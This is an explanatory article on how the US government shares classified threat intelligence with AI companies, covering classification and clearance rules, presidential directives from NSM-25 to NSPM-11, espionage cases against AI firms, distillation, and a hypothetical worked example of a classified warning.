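# Government sharing of classified threat intelligence with AI companies

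## What classified threat intelligence is and why AI companies want it

Threat intelligence is information about who is attacking or spying on a target, what methods they use, and how to detect them. The United States government gathers much of it by watching foreign spies and hackers. It classifies much of what it learns, restricting access because release would damage national security. AI companies, the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are now among the targets. Sharing classified threat intelligence with them means that an agency gives a private firm secret warnings that most of its staff are not allowed to read.

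On 24 October 2024, the White House issued a memorandum, NSM-25, directing agencies to give AI developers timely information on cybersecurity and counterintelligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Tasks US Intel Agencies With Hunting Down AI Theft* (2024). Counterintelligence is the work of detecting and stopping foreign intelligence services, including their recruitment of insiders. The Trump administration replaced NSM-25 with another memorandum, NSPM-11, on 5 June 2026.

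### How the government restricts information

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the basic rules for classifying information. An official may classify information only if he or she can identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. Information is Confidential if its release could damage national security, Secret if it could cause serious damage, and Top Secret if it could cause "exceptionally grave damage". If a foreign intelligence service broke into an AI company, a report on the hackers' usual way of getting in might be Secret. A report that also named an informant inside that service would probably be Top Secret, because the informant could die if it leaked.

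A clearance is an official finding that a person is eligible to see classified information up to a given level. A head of security with a Secret clearance may not read a Top Secret report, even if it is about hackers in her own company's network. She must also sign a nondisclosure agreement before she reads anything classified. AI companies have begun to use "clearance" for their internal access levels too. NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices* reports that Anthropic announced plans in 2025 to introduce "multiple clearance levels" for employees. Those levels govern access to Anthropic's data, and the government does not recognize them.

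A security clearance is not enough to see classified information. The order also requires a "need to know", meaning that the person must need the particular information for an authorised purpose. An engineer who holds a Top Secret clearance from an earlier job at a defence contractor is not entitled to see a report about hackers attacking her present employer unless an agency decides that she needs it. An older directive by the Director of Central Intelligence tied access to an "authorized governmental function". Protecting a private company's trade secrets is not obviously such a function, so someone in government has to decide that it is.

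The agency that produced the intelligence, called the originator, can also restrict sharing. By default, an agency that holds another agency's classified report may pass it to a third party who meets the access conditions. The originator can remove that permission by marking the report as originator-controlled, or ORCON. An FBI agent in San Francisco who holds a CIA report with that marking must then ask the CIA before briefing the company the report concerns. *ICPG 710.1*, guidance from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), lets the originator approve some recipients in advance. In a 2006 memo, which appears in The Intercept's *Taking More Counterterrorism Reporting Out of ORCON Channels* (2018), a manager at the National Security Agency reported that avoiding the marking had raised the dissemination of certain counterterrorism intelligence by 75 percent. The manager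 was describing their own side's success, and the figure counts reports sent, not whether they helped anyone.

Originators guard their reports mainly to protect sources and methods, meaning the people who supply secrets and the technical means of collecting them. A recipient can expose a source by acting on a report, even without leaking it. Suppose an agency reads a hacking team's private messages and learns which server the team will use next week. The server's address is harmless in itself, but if an AI company blocks it before it has been used, the hackers may guess that somebody is reading their messages, and the agency would then lose access to their later plans.

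To share classified intelligence more widely, agencies usually use a tear line, a part of the report reworded so that it can be released at a lower classification or none. On older reports, a row of dashes marked the line, with the reworded version below it. ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination* has governed the practice since 2012. Under that policy, the text below the line should give the substance "without identifying sensitive sources, methods, or other operational information" (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, 2012). This can work well for a server address, but it works badly when the substance is hard to separate from the source, for instance when only three people attended the meeting that the report describes.

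The order's emergency exception also lets an agency head disclose classified information to people who are not eligible for it when this is necessary to meet an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. This would seem to cover a plan to attack an engineer, but it applies less clearly to the secret copying of a training method.

### Warnings about hackers and warnings about people

Cybersecurity information describes machines and techniques, such as the addresses of servers that attackers use, samples of their malicious software, and the flaws they exploit. A company's engineers can act on it within hours by blocking the addresses, searching old logs for earlier connections to them, and repairing the flaws. This raises modest privacy problems, such as when an address belongs to a university whose computer the hackers took over, or when the logs hold customers' data.

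Counterintelligence information is about people, such as a suspected recruiter or an employee whom a foreign service has picked out. A November 2026 indictment gives an idea of what it looks like. A federal grand jury charged a Russian man, Igor D'iu, with acting as an agent of Moscow and spying on the staff of a Silicon Valley technology and defence company. A person familiar with the investigation identified the company as Palantir, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice charges Russian for targeting Palantir as foreign agent*. Prosecutors allege that his handlers told him to photograph employees' laptop screens in a coffee shop, and that he followed one woman for nearly 30 miles as she drove, according to CBS News' *U.S. indicts alleged Russian agent for spying on Silicon Valley defense firm*. FBI agents found a notebook with the addresses of ten employees, and personal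 profiles of three. D'iu has not stood trial.

Prosecutors say the man was looking up home addresses in August. If an agency had learned of the handlers' orders then, the company would have needed a description of him and the names of the people he was after, so that it could alert them; a firewall rule would not have helped. This kind of warning contains private details about people who have done nothing wrong.

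A warning that an employee may be working for a foreign service is harder to handle. The company can cut that person's access, watch them or fire them, possibly on evidence that neither the employee nor the company is allowed to see. An employee who is wrongly suspected has little chance to respond. According to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, AI companies employ large numbers of foreign nationals, and some Trump administration officials have called the employment of Chinese nationals a security vulnerability. A warning that named a country but no person would put suspicion on hundreds of innocent staff, including some the company most needs to keep.

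### What spies have gone after

The best-documented theft was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to the trial evidence summarized in the Justice Department's press release *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (30 January 2026), Ding copied more than two thousand confidential pages from Google's network to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. Around June 2022 he was in talks to become chief technology officer of a start-up in China, and by early 2023 he was setting up his own Chinese company. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Late in 2023 he applied to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai. He resigned that winter, less than two weeks after downloading the files to his own computer. The jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage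 and seven of stealing trade secrets, and the FBI called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

Ding took designs for the chips and networking hardware used in training, and for the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. He was not convicted of taking model weights, the learned numbers that make up a finished model. Weights are an obvious target because whoever copies them can run the model without paying to train it. But they fill large files, and a company can watch for large files leaving its network, whereas training methods are much easier to carry out. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that some secrets worth 100 million dollars amount to a few lines of code, and that people were surely trying to steal them. TechRider's *CEO-ul Anthropic susține că spioni din China încearcă să fure „secrete algoritmice”*,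 which relays his remarks, adds that he called more government help "very important" without specifying what kind. That month Anthropic had urged the White House to have intelligence agencies work with the leading AI developers on their security. Amodei was speaking as an interested party and gave no example of such a theft. But an employee can memorise a few lines of code, and a company facing that risk may learn more from intelligence about who is courting the employee than from any list of servers.

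Other cases also involve insiders. A California grand jury has indicted three engineers on charges of conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other technology firms, according to the Justice Department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*. The department says confidential data went to Iran and other places. At OpenAI, employees found a recording device on 30 September 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a television in an executive conference room. Federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, in October. The Free Press Journal's *FBI Director Kash Patel Says Protecting American SI Innovation Is 'Critically Important'* describes the criminal complaint. The engineer pleaded not guilty on 6 November to illegally intercepting communications, and his lawyer has pointed out that prosecutors did not charge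 him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent.

Some would-be insiders get caught when they apply for jobs. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), published by The Next Web, summarises a November 2026 *Financial Times* report on state espionage against the largest technology companies. The report describes OpenAI walling off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles, and AI companies hiring intelligence veterans. Constantin also quotes the filing Anthropic made with the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public, in which the company says it has been, and expects to go on being, "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". Much of the risk section in such filings is hypothetical, but this statement partly describes something that has already happened. It doesn't specify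 how many applicants there were, whether any got in, or whether a government sent them. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic also warned that outsiders could press existing employees to hand over sensitive data.

Someone can copy a model without a break-in through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs, in this case without the owner's permission. Anyone who can query a model enough times can attempt it. The Chinese company DeepSeek has been accused of copying OpenAI's GPT models. According to El Español's *La paranoia de OpenAI crece mientras le roban ingenieros y amenazan espías* (2025), this accelerated OpenAI's security measures.

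### What each side can see

Six parts of the government matter most:

- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, and its AI Security Center works with industry on protecting AI systems from foreign attackers.
- The FBI investigates espionage inside the United States and deals with the companies that spies have targeted.
- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the intelligence agencies and issues common rules for them, which ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* lists.
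- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, warns companies and civilian agencies about hacking, largely in unclassified form.
- The Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and has its own intelligence office and long practice in guarding technical secrets.
- The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluates AI models with the companies' cooperation and is not an intelligence agency.

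Together, these agencies can collect information that no company lawfully can. They can read a foreign service's messages, run informants inside it, and notice that the recruiter who approached an engineer at one AI company approached engineers at two others last year, when each company alone would see only a friendly stranger. According to Mint, OpenAI has trained its staff with a scenario in which a spy who has a child befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground. Such training makes people wary of everyone, but identifying the spy requires watching the spy's employers.

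Companies see what happens on their own premises and systems, such as who opened a file, who entered a room, and what a customer asked a model to do. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports, citing the company's filing, that in September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to attempt intrusions at roughly 30 targets worldwide. Anthropic could see this activity because the attackers were its users.

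In the OpenAI case, prosecutors say the engineer used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, the sort of search an employer can log. He was also in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Employers normally can't see such contact, and nothing public indicates that any agency knew of it before OpenAI's employees found the device.

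A company also needs good internal access controls to use a warning. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told The Indian Express that anybody with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many of its projects. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security programme is working. If access was that broad, investigators who received a tip that somebody was leaking a particular method would have had a very long list of suspects.

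The government and companies share information about spies and hackers in both directions, and the two are easy to confuse because officials and companies call both "partnership." OpenAI's employees found the device, and the company then worked with federal investigators. The Justice Department thanked Google for its cooperation in the Ding case. In both cases, the known help went from the company to the government, mostly as evidence for a prosecution, and no one at the company needed a clearance to give it. The 2024 memorandum called for the government to share information with companies, and a company's record of reporting to the FBI is not evidence that the FBI or anyone else has warned it of anything.

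## What presidential directives ordered, 2024 to 2026

The order to give AI developers timely warnings about spies and hackers appears in a White House fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), released the same day as NSM-25. The fact sheet also says that NSM-25 made collecting intelligence on foreign operations against American AI "a top-tier intelligence priority". NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is more cautious, and its public text does not order any agency to warn a particular company about a spy or a hacker.

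In a presidential directive, "shall" instructs an agency to act, often by a deadline, and "may" permits it to act. A statement that something "is the policy of the United States Government" sets an aim that no particular agency or official has to act on.

### The clauses of NSM-25

These are the clauses that come closest to helping a company defend itself, or to checking that agencies did so:

| Clause | Who had to act | What they had to do | Deadline | Could an outsider check? |
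|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2(a) | Nobody in particular | Give "appropriate Government assistance" outside government, as necessary | None | No |
| 3.2(b)(i) | National Security Council staff and ODNI | Review intelligence priorities and recommend changes | 22 January 2025 | No |
| 3.2(b)(ii) | ODNI, with five departments and other intelligence agencies | List weak points in the AI supply chain, then reduce the risks | 22 April 2025, then ongoing | No |
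| 3.3(h)(ii) | Defense Department, CISA, FBI and NSA | Publish unclassified security guidance | None | Yes |
| 4.1(c)(i) | Four departments, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies | Revise their own hiring policies, including faster clearances | None | Only if agencies publish the policies |
| 6(b)(i) | ODNI and six other bodies | Report to the president on what they had done | 21 July 2025, then yearly | No |

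Section 3.2 of Biden's directive dealt with foreign spying. It said that foreign states "almost certainly" wanted to obtain American advances in AI, and it listed their usual methods as research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and hacking. It made it policy to protect American AI and to give "appropriate Government assistance" where necessary. That phrase could cover anything from general advice about passwords to a classified briefing for OpenAI's head of security, and no agency was assigned to decide which kind of help to give.

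The 90-day review concerned the lists that intelligence agencies use to decide what to collect, the President's Intelligence Priorities and the National Intelligence Priorities Framework. The lists affect companies indirectly, because an agency with few linguists and informants will assign them to subjects near the top, and it can't warn Google about a recruiter it had no reason to look for. Officials only had to review the lists and recommend changes, although the fact sheet described the change as already made. A higher priority would also affect only what the agencies learn, not whether they share it with companies.

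Within 180 days, ODNI also had to identify the "critical nodes" in the AI supply chain and the most plausible ways for foreign actors to disrupt or compromise them. A factory that is the only source of some component would be an example. From then on, ODNI and the departments working with it had to take all appropriate and lawful steps to reduce the risks. This is probably the best basis in the public text for sharing intelligence with companies, because warning a factory's owner about a plot is an easy way to make it less likely to succeed. But officials could have complied fully by taking other steps instead, such as inspections or prosecutions. The clause is also about a supply chain, which suggests chip factories and data centres at least as much as the companies that train the models.

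Biden did single out training methods for protection, but through a different body, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. Section 3.2 required the committee to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to proprietary training techniques or algorithmic improvements. These reviews might stop a hostile investor from buying a way into an AI company, but they wouldn't help when a recruiter approaches an engineer directly.

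Section 3.3(h) directed the Defense Department, CISA, the FBI and the NSA to publish unclassified guidance, where appropriate, on known vulnerabilities and threats to AI systems, and on ways to avoid, detect and limit them during training and deployment. Hackers can read this guidance too, so it can't name the server that a hacking team plans to use next week, though it can advise a company to limit who may copy model weights.

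Section 3.3 also set up a channel for warning companies about their own models. If an agency found that a model's capabilities could seriously harm the public, the AI Safety Institute (the Commerce Department's testing centre, since renamed) was to be the primary contact for telling the developer and recommending what to do. The public text set up no such channel for warnings about people trying to steal a model.

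Section 4.1 of the memorandum directed agencies to use "expedited security clearance procedures", but only to address a shortage of AI talent "within Government". This might have helped a researcher who left OpenAI for the Pentagon, but not OpenAI's head of security, who needs a clearance to read warnings while working at the company. The section also required the Defense Department and ODNI to keep in regular contact with AI companies, but the purpose was for officials to learn about new capabilities. Sections 4.2 to 6 cover the government's own use of AI, international agreements and coordination between agencies, and contain nothing on clearing company employees.

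The missing order may be in a classified annex. Section 1 refers to an annex on "additional sensitive national security issues", including countering adversaries' use of AI. That example concerns foreign governments using AI rather than stealing it, but the word "including" means the annex may cover other issues. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, made the same claim about priorities as the fact sheet when he presented the memorandum. *How the Biden Administration Memo Affects Private Sector*, from ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes him as saying that it "establishes" threats to the AI sector as a top-tier priority. His speech adds little independent confirmation, because it and the fact sheet came from the same White House on the same day. Still, governments usually keep their intelligence priorities secret, so an annex would be the natural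 place to change them.

It is less obvious why an order to brief companies would need to be secret when the White House had just announced it in a press release. The annex may have named particular agencies or kinds of intelligence that the fact sheet left out, or whoever wrote the fact sheet may have turned a policy of "appropriate assistance" into an order because it sounded better. The public text doesn't show which explanation is right. Either way, a company that asked for a briefing in November 2024 could not have pointed to a public clause requiring anyone to provide one.

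### Deadlines under a new president

Biden left office on 20 January 2025. The review of intelligence priorities was due two days later, and the list of weak points was due in April. The American Institute of Physics had noted in its science policy news that most of the memorandum's deadlines fell after Biden's term, leaving much of the work to the next administration's discretion. Both instructions were still formally in force when they came due, because Trump did not rescind NSM-25 until June 2026.

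Neither product was meant for publication. The review was to end in recommendations about secret priorities, and the government would be right to withhold a list of the best ways to sabotage the American AI industry. The public would therefore not see whether ODNI finished both on time or quietly dropped them.

Section 6 provided a check inside the government. By 21 July 2025, the heads of the State, Defense, Commerce and Energy departments, ODNI, the United States mission to the United Nations and the Agency for International Development each had to send the president a "detailed accounting" of what they had done, including under the classified annex. ODNI was to report for all the intelligence agencies and attach the NSA's and CIA's own reports in full. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, and the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, were not on the list, although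 ODNI's report would have covered their intelligence offices. The reports were due annually, but Trump rescinded the memorandum before the second round, so agencies can have reported under it at most once.

In *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the Trump White House explained why it had replaced NSM-25. It called the memorandum outdated and complained of "ideological mandates" and dangerous dependence on single vendors. These complaints concern how agencies buy and use AI. They are not evidence that the new administration objected to protecting AI companies from spies, or that it had carried out section 3.2.

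### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

The Trump administration set out its own approach on 23 July 2025 in the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a strategy that covers topics from training electricians to controlling chip exports. Its instructions are "recommended policy actions". Most name a lead agency, but those on sharing security information have no deadlines.

The best known of these is an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Such centres already exist in other industries, such as banking, where companies pool reports of attacks so that others can defend against them. The Department of Homeland Security would lead the new one, working with the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. It would promote the sharing of "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure, such as power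 grids and hospitals.

This item sounds close to what AI companies want, but it appears in a part of the plan about infrastructure operators that use AI, which addresses threats such as tampering with the data a hospital's system learns from. An AI company might join the centre and learn something useful about attacks on its customers, but the item doesn't commit anyone to tell the company if a foreign service is trying to recruit its engineers. An outsider could check on the centre fairly easily, because it would need members, staff and usually a website.

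Homeland Security was also to issue guidance to companies on responding to AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats, and agencies were to share the AI vulnerabilities they knew of with the private sector "as appropriate", through existing channels. A company can use a report of a flaw to repair it, but the report doesn't identify who has been exploiting the flaw or what they were after. Agencies can often share such reports without revealing a source.

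The plan also addresses AI developers directly. *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, quotes the plan's aim of enabling the private sector to protect AI innovations from "malicious cyber actors, insider threats, and others". According to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, this would involve the Commerce Department's testing centre working with the Defense Department and Homeland Security. The inclusion of insiders matters because they are the harder part of the problem. But the plan does not specify what help companies would get, which could range from a classified warning about a named employee to general advice on hiring.

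The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) wrote the plan and oversees it. For a hearing in January 2026, six months after the plan was published, the House Science Committee (2026) listed questions that included how OSTP was coordinating with federal agencies to carry it out. The question suggests that the plan had left this open, but it doesn't prove delay, because a committee can ask it about any plan.

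### A promise about distillation

The government made a narrower promise in plainer words in April 2026. On 23 April, OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, sent agency heads a memorandum, NSTM-4, about the copying of American models through distillation. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026), Kratsios accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale campaigns that used proxy accounts, which hide who the customer is, and jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its restrictions. He committed the government to sharing information with AI companies, helping them coordinate with each other, developing best practices with them, and exploring ways to hold the foreign actors accountable.

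The first commitment is that the government will share information with AI companies about foreign attempts at large-scale distillation, "including the tactics employed and actors involved", as quoted in *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), an article on the national security law site Just Security. Of everything the White House published on the subject between 2024 and 2026, this is the clearest statement that the government will tell AI companies who is targeting them.

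The word "actors" is the valuable part because a company under attack by distillation already has most of the other evidence. The attackers are its customers, so it might see thousands of accounts in different countries, with different payment cards, sending suspiciously similar questions, and it could guess that they are connected. Identifying the laboratory behind them may require reading that laboratory's messages, which the NSA can do and Anthropic can't. That information would often be classified, so the company would need someone eligible to receive it.

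The promise had no deadline. The Next Web (2026) described the memorandum as a policy statement, not an executive order or a binding regulation, and said its practical force would depend on what followed. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argued in *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) that the memorandum needed specific accountability mechanisms and a link to policy on advanced chips. An outsider could check the third commitment by looking for published best practices. The first is much harder to check, because a company that receives a useful tip has good reasons to keep quiet about it.

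The next day, according to Just Security, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn their foreign counterparts about three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing. American AI companies learned little from those names, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already publicly accused such laboratories. Just Security notes that the public debate had so far rested on what the targeted American companies disclosed.

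The second commitment matters because a warning to one company is more useful if that company can pass it on. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but shared little about distillation through it because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed competitors to share, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Just Security. The Just Security writer, whose organisation had asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance, thinks narrow security sharing would survive a legal challenge but that cautious company lawyers will slow it down anyway. The two agencies gave similar reassurance about sharing cybersecurity information in 2014, and Congress wrote it into the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was due to expire on 30 September 2026. Even with clear antitrust rules, companies could share only what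 they were free to disclose, so a classified warning would stay with the company that received it.

On 22 April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a related bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to Just Security, the executive branch would have 180 days after enactment to determine which foreign entities had extracted capabilities from American models, how they did it, and whether their governments had helped. It would publish a list of the attackers, and the president could impose sanctions on them. The bill would also set up a voluntary, confidential channel for companies to tell the government what they have seen. Just Security presumes that the government would share information with companies too, but the channel it describes runs from companies to officials.

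The bill's reporting requirement is more useful here. The assessment would have to cover the help the government gives model owners against distillation, and a report would go to Congress 30 days later, with yearly updates for three years. Officials would have to account for that help to someone outside the executive branch for the first time. Industry groups worried about the costs, especially for cloud providers, which would have to screen customers more carefully. When Just Security's article came out, the bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate, and its supporters could attach it to that year's defence authorisation bill, the annual law that sets military policy.

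### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which would produce classified information about AI companies' own products. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a secret process for testing how good AI models are at hacking. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, gives the deadline as 1 August. If a model does well enough, the NSA's director may designate it a "covered frontier model". The agencies are to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate".

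Such an assessment describes what a company's own model can do, whereas threat intelligence identifies who is attacking the company, but the practical problem is similar. The tests might reveal hacking techniques that the NSA itself uses, which would be a good reason to classify them. A company without cleared staff might then learn that its model had crossed the threshold but not how, which its engineers would need to know to make the model safer. The order doesn't specify who at a company may read an assessment. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, warned that the phrase "as appropriate" could leave developers with limited insight, that the order sets no time limits for a response, and that a developer would find it hard to challenge a designation based on a classified record. IAPS noted that the order also leaves open how much about the criteria will become public.

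The order also lets developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using the section to create a licensing requirement. The government would have to protect the model with rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and "insider-risk".

A separate clause gave the Treasury until 2 July to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the AI industry and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse would find and confirm software flaws and coordinate the distribution of fixes. AI companies are likely to contribute a good deal, because their models are increasingly good at finding flaws. In return, they would receive reports of flaws, including some in software they use. The order states a policy of protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but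 none of its tasks involves warning an AI company that someone is trying to steal from it.

### NSPM-11

Three days later Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced NSM-25. Most of it is about providing AI to soldiers and intelligence officers, but clause 4(c) is about protecting the companies that make it.

Under 4(c), four officials had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to "develop partnerships with willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced American AI, including against distillation. They are the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defense secretary), the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence, and the director of the NSA, acting through its AI Security Center. The partnerships "may include sharing threat intelligence". They may also include joint exercises that attack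 AI systems to find weaknesses, help vetting staff, joint security research, better protection for data centres, and the kind of technical support defence contractors receive.

This clause is in some ways better than anything in the public text of NSM-25, because it mentions threat intelligence by name, identifies the officials responsible and gives them a deadline. But it orders them to develop partnerships, which may or may not include sharing threat intelligence. If the NSA had run one joint exercise with one company in September, it could have reported success without passing on any warnings. The word "willing" also gives the companies a choice, and some might hesitate to let intelligence agencies so close to their staff and systems.

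Clause 4(c) does not require the FBI or CISA to act, although the FBI's director is one of the memorandum's addressees. Both agencies can still warn companies under their existing powers. But a warning about an insider, such as an engineer in San Francisco, would most likely start with the FBI, while the NSA, which does have a duty under 4(c), mainly watches foreign communications. The clause may therefore do more for warnings about hackers than for warnings about insiders.

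The exception is "assisting with personnel vetting", which the memorandum does not explain. It could mean that the government would help companies decide what to look for in an applicant's history. It could also mean that agencies would check names against their own files, which would be more useful but also more troubling. An intelligence agency might immediately recognise one of the applicants with false identities whom Anthropic has reported. It might also raise a doubt about an honest applicant whose cousin works for a foreign government, and that applicant would be rejected without ever learning why. Such vetting is not a security clearance, and the clause does not tell agencies to grant clearances to company employees.

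An outsider would struggle to tell whether the officials met the October deadline meaningfully. NSPM-11 requires agencies to submit a document to White House officials before publication for some other tasks, such as writing standard methods for testing AI systems, but they don't have to submit or publish anything for 4(c). NSPM-11 also doesn't require yearly reports to the president like those under NSM-25. The best outside evidence would be an announcement by an agency or a company, but a partnership announcement would not reveal whether the partnership included intelligence. Companies can't sue to enforce the task, since Trump stated in both NSPM-11 and Executive Order 14409 that they create no enforceable rights. He also made both subject to available funding.

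NSPM-11 was also to have a classified annex within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. The annex could require sharing or forbid certain kinds. The White House promised more in its 2024 fact sheet than the public order contained. It claimed less in the 2026 fact sheet, which offered companies "new partnerships" against global threats but did not mention threat intelligence.

Trump also changed the public instructions on what intelligence agencies should look for. NSM-25 had ordered a review to improve their knowledge of foreign intelligence threats to the American AI industry. NSPM-11 rescinds that memorandum and its associated guidance. It instead requires the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting information on foreign AI technology, its uses, and related foreign policies that threaten the United States. Agencies doing this work might well come across a plan to steal from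 an American company, but their aim would be to understand foreign AI, such as China's models. NSPM-11 provides for sharing the results only with allies, through the State Department.

Section 3(b) is mainly about punishing contractors, but it could also affect a company's access to warnings. Agency heads must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable or alter an AI system the military depends on unless the government approves. This matters because the Defense Department had announced agreements with eight leading AI companies in May 2026 to put their systems on its classified networks.

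Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year if they consider the relationship necessary for national security, and "threat intelligence sharing" is one of the permitted reasons. Each exception requires extra oversight, and the agency head must report it in writing within 30 days to two of the president's advisers. The clause does not specify who would share intelligence with whom, so it could protect a service in which an AI company tells the government about hackers among its users, one in which the government warns the company, or both.

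An agency can pass on an unclassified warning to a company without a contract. A contract can matter a great deal for classified warnings, because companies commonly get a facility clearance, the official finding that a company may have access to classified information, in order to do government work. A company in dispute with the administration, as Anthropic has been, could lose that work and then the reason for its clearance, even though foreign spies would have as much reason as before to target it. Its access to classified warnings might then depend on an exception that lasts a year at most, granted by the agency that had just cancelled its contracts.

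## How a classified warning reaches a company employee and what the employee may do with it

NSPM-11 allows agencies to offer threat intelligence to AI companies, but it does not clear anyone to receive that intelligence. An official with a classified warning still has to follow the ordinary rules on access to classified information. Presidents wrote most of these rules between 1995 and 2015, with civil servants, defence contractors and power grid operators in mind. A hypothetical case shows how the rules would apply to an AI company.

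A foreign intelligence officer posing as an investor named Alan Reece has twice taken Martin Vogel, an engineer at an AI company in San Francisco, out to dinner. Vogel, a German citizen and US permanent resident, has told Reece nothing secret and thinks he wants to finance a start-up. A CIA informant inside Reece's intelligence service reports the dinners. The NSA intercepts messages in which the same service's hackers discuss two servers for copying the company's files. They have used the first server against other firms for months. They rented the second last week and have not used it yet.

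Judith Moss, an American, runs the subsidiary that does the company's Pentagon work, so she holds a Secret clearance. Owen Pryce, the head of security, decides which accounts to watch and which servers to block, but he is British and has no clearance.

### What the CIA and the NSA release

Both reports start out Top Secret, to protect the informant and the interception. The White House's classification order limits how much of each report stays at that level. Officials must mark each portion separately, so a Top Secret report can contain a Secret paragraph and an unclassified one. If they seriously doubt which level is right, they must choose the lower. Whenever practicable, they must also write a version that can be released at the lowest possible level. A busy analyst can decide that this isn't practicable, and a company can't sue to make the government write one.

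The FBI would probably give the briefing, but it would need permission from both the CIA and the NSA if they have marked their reports as originator-controlled. Officials are supposed to contact originators early under *Sharing of Cyber Threat Indicators and Defensive Measures by the Federal Government* (2016), the joint procedures of ODNI and the Departments of Homeland Security, Defense and Justice. But each originator has its own process for release requests, so the CIA might agree within days while the NSA was still deciding. The company would then hear about Reece but not about the servers.

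Without that marking, the FBI could pass the reports to a "U.S. entity" on its own judgment, as long as the recipient met the conditions for access. The codified text of the 2009 order, the White House's *EO 13526* (2010), defines such entities to include private companies that are part of the nation's critical infrastructure. An electricity company plainly qualifies, but a chatbot company is a less obvious case. It might qualify even if it isn't critical infrastructure, because the definition isn't exhaustive.

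Suppose the two agencies agree on these versions:

| | Top Secret | Secret | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the warning | An informant and intercepted messages, but not the informant's name | Not given | Not given |
| The recruiter | The name Reece uses, his service, and his plan for the next dinner | The name Reece uses and his service | Foreign spies are posing as investors |
| The engineer | Vogel's name and an account of both dinners | Vogel's name | Spies are approaching engineers at AI companies |
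| First server | Address and the hackers' plans for it | Address | Address |
| Second server | Address and the hackers' plans for it | Address, with an instruction not to block it yet | Nothing |

The account of the dinners stays at Top Secret because few people in the foreign service knew about them. The address of the first server is easy to release because other victims have probably seen it in their own logs. Blocking the second server could reveal the interception, because nobody has used that server yet.

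Vogel's name is harder to share. Intelligence reports usually replace the names of Americans and permanent residents with a phrase such as "U.S. person 1", and someone has to request the name and justify the request. Vogel's job and Reece's website may both be public, but the order also lets officials classify a combination of unclassified facts if it reveals a connection that needs protecting, and here that connection is what the warning conveys.

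Under another of Obama's orders, Executive Order 13636 of 2013, the government must make every reasonable effort to produce timely unclassified reports that identify the specific target of a cyber threat, according to a summary by ODNI, DHS, DoD and DOJ. Such a report could tell the company that hackers had targeted it. The policy covers cyber threats, so it does not require the FBI to make a similar effort in Reece's case.

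### Who may hear the Secret version

Before telling Moss about Vogel, the FBI agent has to confirm that she holds a clearance and needs this particular information. The agent can't take the company's word for either. The White House's *Executive Order 12968* (1995, amended in 2008) makes this the duty of whoever already holds the classified information. It also rules out access based on rank, so being chief executive doesn't entitle someone to the briefing.

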